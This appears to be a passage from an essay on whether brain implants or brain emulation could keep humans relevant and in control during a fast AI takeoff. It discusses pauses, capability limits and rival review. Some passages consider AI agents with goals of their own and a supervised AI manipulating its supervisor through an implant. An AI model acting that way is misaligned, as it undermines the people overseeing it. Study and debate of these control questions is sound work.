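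Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, hopes AI will feel like an extension of herself and not like a coworker she must "desperately try to keep up with". Her new employer, Conduit, trains models to turn brain signals into text, using sensors worn outside the skull. Such a device could reach people much sooner than an implant because it wouldn't require surgery. She imagines a morning in 2027 when an AI agent has been working on her experiment for over a day. She glances at each part of the results for ten seconds, and the device turns her reactions into instructions. This would save her some typing, but it wouldn't help her understand a result that was too difficult for her.

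### Cyborg horses and the Model T

On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with Ford's Model T. They accept that someone could, in principle, build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but say it would not arrive before the car or at about the same time, even if work had started 20 years before the first mass-market car.

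The comparison between a cyborg horse and a car works well for judging whether augmented humans could keep pace with AI, because most of what would help the cyborg would help the machine more. Carmakers could put a better engine straight into a car, while the horse's builders would also have to connect it to bone and muscle. Similarly, a company can run a better AI model as a standalone system long before anyone works out how to connect it to a brain.

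Comparing AI and augmented humans to cars and cyborg horses has other weaknesses. A car couldn't help anyone build a cyborg horse, whereas AI could design brain interfaces. People would then get the interfaces sooner, although AI would probably be far ahead by that time. If AI then stopped improving because of a physical limit or government intervention, augmented humans might eventually catch up.

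The comparison of humans to horses replaced by cars is also weak evidence about whether augmented humans would stay relevant. People, unlike horses, decided where cars went, and they didn't need to be as fast as a car to drive one. However, an AI agent might have goals of its own, which a car does not, so people may not be able to direct it the way they direct a car.

Yudkowsky and Soares also worry, in a footnote, that AI researchers might find a partial understanding of the brain's "data format" for beliefs and experience useful before neuroscientists finish decoding it. That seems plausible, because an AI researcher can test a rough idea on a small model within days and discard it if it fails, while testing a rough idea about writing to the brain could injure someone.

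Such knowledge could already reach AI companies in some ways. OpenAI plans to work with Merge Labs on scientific AI models, and Bashkansky imagines that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to read Conduit's representations of thoughts directly. It is unclear how much this would speed up AI. AI has improved very quickly without the brain's data format, and a decoder for cursor movements reveals little about how people reason. The worry applies mainly to research into how the brain learns and stores knowledge, which is the research augmentation needs most.

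### Better decisions early in takeoff

The smarter humans Yudkowsky and Soares hope for could help even in a short time if they influenced decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to let an AI train its successor or whether to trust a new safety test.

Suppose a takeoff involves ten such decisions, any one mistake is disastrous, and people get each decision right 90% of the time. Their chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If augmentation raises the success rate to 95%, the chance becomes 60%. If augmentation arrives only after the fifth decision, the chance is 46%. These numbers are invented, and real decisions affect one another, but a modest improvement in judgment could matter even if augmented people didn't keep pace with AI.

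Early decisions will probably come before the implants are ready. Influencing them would take fewer implants than most other ways for augmented humans to matter, because a small number of executives, officials and researchers may make the decisions that matter. However, these people would have to accept surgery for a device with little testing behind it, or trust the advice of volunteers who had accepted it.

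A lack of intelligence may not be the main problem, either. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Landymore reports that Amodei acknowledged this was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for. He already knew the case for a longer wait, so a more intelligent Amodei might have made the same choice. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI argues cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules.

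Augmentation would not remove that pressure, but it might help people find a better option, such as a reliable way for each company to check that its rivals are also waiting.

### Keeping authority over faster systems

People can have authority over others who know more than they do. A judge can decide a case without being able to do the expert witnesses' jobs, partly because the experts criticise one another's evidence and can't ignore the ruling. According to SmokingJoe, Musk similarly wants competing AI companies to review each other's frontier models for a week or two before release, and expects their rivalry to keep them honest.

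None of this requires a brain implant, but the people in charge would have to understand the reviews, and they would be under pressure to hurry. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as it has recently, it would make nearly five months' worth of progress, at the recent pace, during a two-week review. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of humans and machines. This claim is about whether people stay relevant, and it depends on whether an implant could help someone follow an argument that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

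An implant that did so might also let the AI influence the person supervising it. In an online discussion of merging, one commenter asked why people would control AI better through an implant than through a keyboard, since information would flow both ways, and how anyone could tell whether the humans or the AI were really in charge. Another asked how a person could keep any agency when the mind attached to theirs made better decisions 90% of the time. Even if the AI never manipulated them, the person would have good reason to go along with it.

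An implant that only records brain activity would avoid most of the risk of manipulation, but it would probably have to stimulate the brain to improve someone's understanding. Engineers could prevent the supervised AI from controlling the stimulation, perhaps by having a separate, simpler system control it. The supervisor would then depend on that system being trustworthy and good enough to explain what a much more capable AI was doing.

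### Slowing AI down

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI research, and consider augmentation worthwhile but "no substitute" for a halt. Some AI executives now support milder measures. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit.

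This would tie AI's progress to augmentation. If A is AI's capability, H is people's, and M is the highest ratio that the rules allow, then

A ≤ M × H

Once AI reaches the limit, it can improve only as fast as people do, unless better safety methods justify a higher M. If augmented people doubled in capability every five years, AI could too. Its effective compute has recently doubled about every three and a half months on average, roughly 17 times as fast. People would remain relevant however late the implants came, as long as M stayed below K, the ratio at which people stop mattering.

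To enforce such a rule, someone would have to measure both sides. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is convenient for comparing models, but a person's skill at guessing the next word is weak evidence of whether they can supervise an AI. OpenAI's other suggestion, to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, fits people better, and an augmented supervisor might be able to monitor models that nobody else could. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

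Amodei's 14-day wait would instead set a minimum length for each round of AI improvement. It would allow at most 26 rounds a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six. A round of implant development might include two years that AI can't shorten, so under either wait, AI would still go through rounds much faster than implants would. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Even with a tenfold speed-up from AI, the 15-year implant project described earlier would take more than 40 times as long as that delay.

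A slowdown long enough for augmentation would not have to stop all AI. Governments could ban general-purpose AI that is smarter than people while allowing narrower systems that design electrodes or analyse brain recordings. If these tools only doubled the speed of the work that AI can speed up, the same project would take 9.5 years. The ban would also make it matter less if AI researchers learned something useful from half-decoded brain data, because they couldn't legally use it to build a superintelligence.

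Governments would have to enforce the ban for about a decade, though, and one secret project could defeat it. Hyperdimensional expects such limits to require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and suspects that society will accept the risks instead. But a slowdown would also give people time for AI safety work that doesn't depend on implants.

### A mixed population of brains and AIs

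In 2023 an essayist on an online forum argued that a slow takeoff would allow merged humans to live alongside many kinds of AI. The essayist expected the rising cost of training to lead developers to customise a few large models with small modules that each add a skill. Users of image generators already combined such modules. Combining them works because the models tend to represent a concept as a direction in a space of numbers, so adding two directions combines two concepts.

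If brains represent concepts in much the same way, a fairly simple formula could translate between brain activity and the numbers inside an AI model. People with implants could then download skills, use the same modules as AI systems and share thoughts directly. The essayist thought bandwidth was the only fundamental obstacle and working interfaces were feasible within a few decades. Merged humans might be able to compete with independent AIs, or work together to stop large populations of AIs from evolving out of control.

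Cursor decoders provide some support, since a simple formula can infer intended movements from neural spikes, but nobody has yet shown that the same approach works for abstract knowledge. Others in the discussion worried about harmful ideas spreading between linked minds like viruses, and about conflict between people who had joined the network and those who hadn't.

One commenter made a more basic objection, that AI's speed would upset the balance even if AI were no smarter than people. An AI that thinks 20 to 100 times as fast as a person could do at least 20 to 100 years of research in a year. Better algorithms might raise its speed to 1,000 times a person's, and new hardware might raise it to between 10,000 and a million times. The commenter concluded that only one to four years would separate the first AI capable of open-ended research from an AI civilisation a million years old. The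 table takes the highest of these speeds and assumes that each improvement takes a year:

| Years since the first such AI | Total years of research, with new hardware | Total years of research, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 3 | about 1 million | 2,100 |

Nearly all of the million years come from the new hardware, which is the most speculative step. The commenter recognised that existing chip factories would be a bottleneck, and offered the figures as a sketch of what was plausible. Waiting for experiments would also slow the AI down. By Cotra's formula, a thousandfold gain in labour makes progress only about 32 times as fast.

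Even 32 times the usual pace is enough for the commenter's argument. Two years at that pace would bring 64 years of progress, while a team developing implants might complete a single round. People would have to prevent this everywhere, because a lapse of a couple of years in any country could let AI pull away. The essayist had expected a slow takeoff partly because there was little evidence in 2023 that AI could improve itself. METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened that reason.

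### Copying the brain into a computer

The commenter conceded that takeoff could stay slow if some people had already moved to hardware about as fast as the AIs'. Whole brain emulation would make this possible, because it removes the limits set by the skull and slow nerve fibres. Engineers could also copy an emulated person, or make that person more intelligent by adding neurons.

*Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes emulation and brain implants as an alternative to research on making AI safe. It argues that a superhuman mind that worked like a human brain would avoid the problems of controlling an AI and giving it the right goals. The plan works only if such a mind comes before artificial general intelligence. The essay suggests that weaker AI could speed up science enough to make this happen, but that would require a slow and smooth takeoff.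 One commenter thinks the general view is that neither emulation nor a good enough brain interface will arrive in time. Amodei's forecast that emulation will take more than ten years also counts against the plan.

The essay overstates the chance that emulation would avoid the problem of control. People's values differ, and adding neurons to someone's emulated brain might change that person's values. A single person running as thousands of fast copies could also become more powerful than any ruler in history.

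Emulation may not count as augmenting a human. If the original person survives the scan, they are no more intelligent than before, and they share the world with a much faster copy. This might satisfy someone who mainly wants human values to shape the future, but a person who hoped to take part themselves would have gained little unless they regarded the copy as themselves.

Brain emulation research meant to give people the advantages of AI could also produce a new kind of AI before it copies anyone. The essay's definition of biological superintelligence includes "neuromorphic AI", a rough simulation that copies enough of the brain's design to behave intelligently. This would probably be easier to build than a faithful emulation because it wouldn't have to reproduce any particular person's memories or character.
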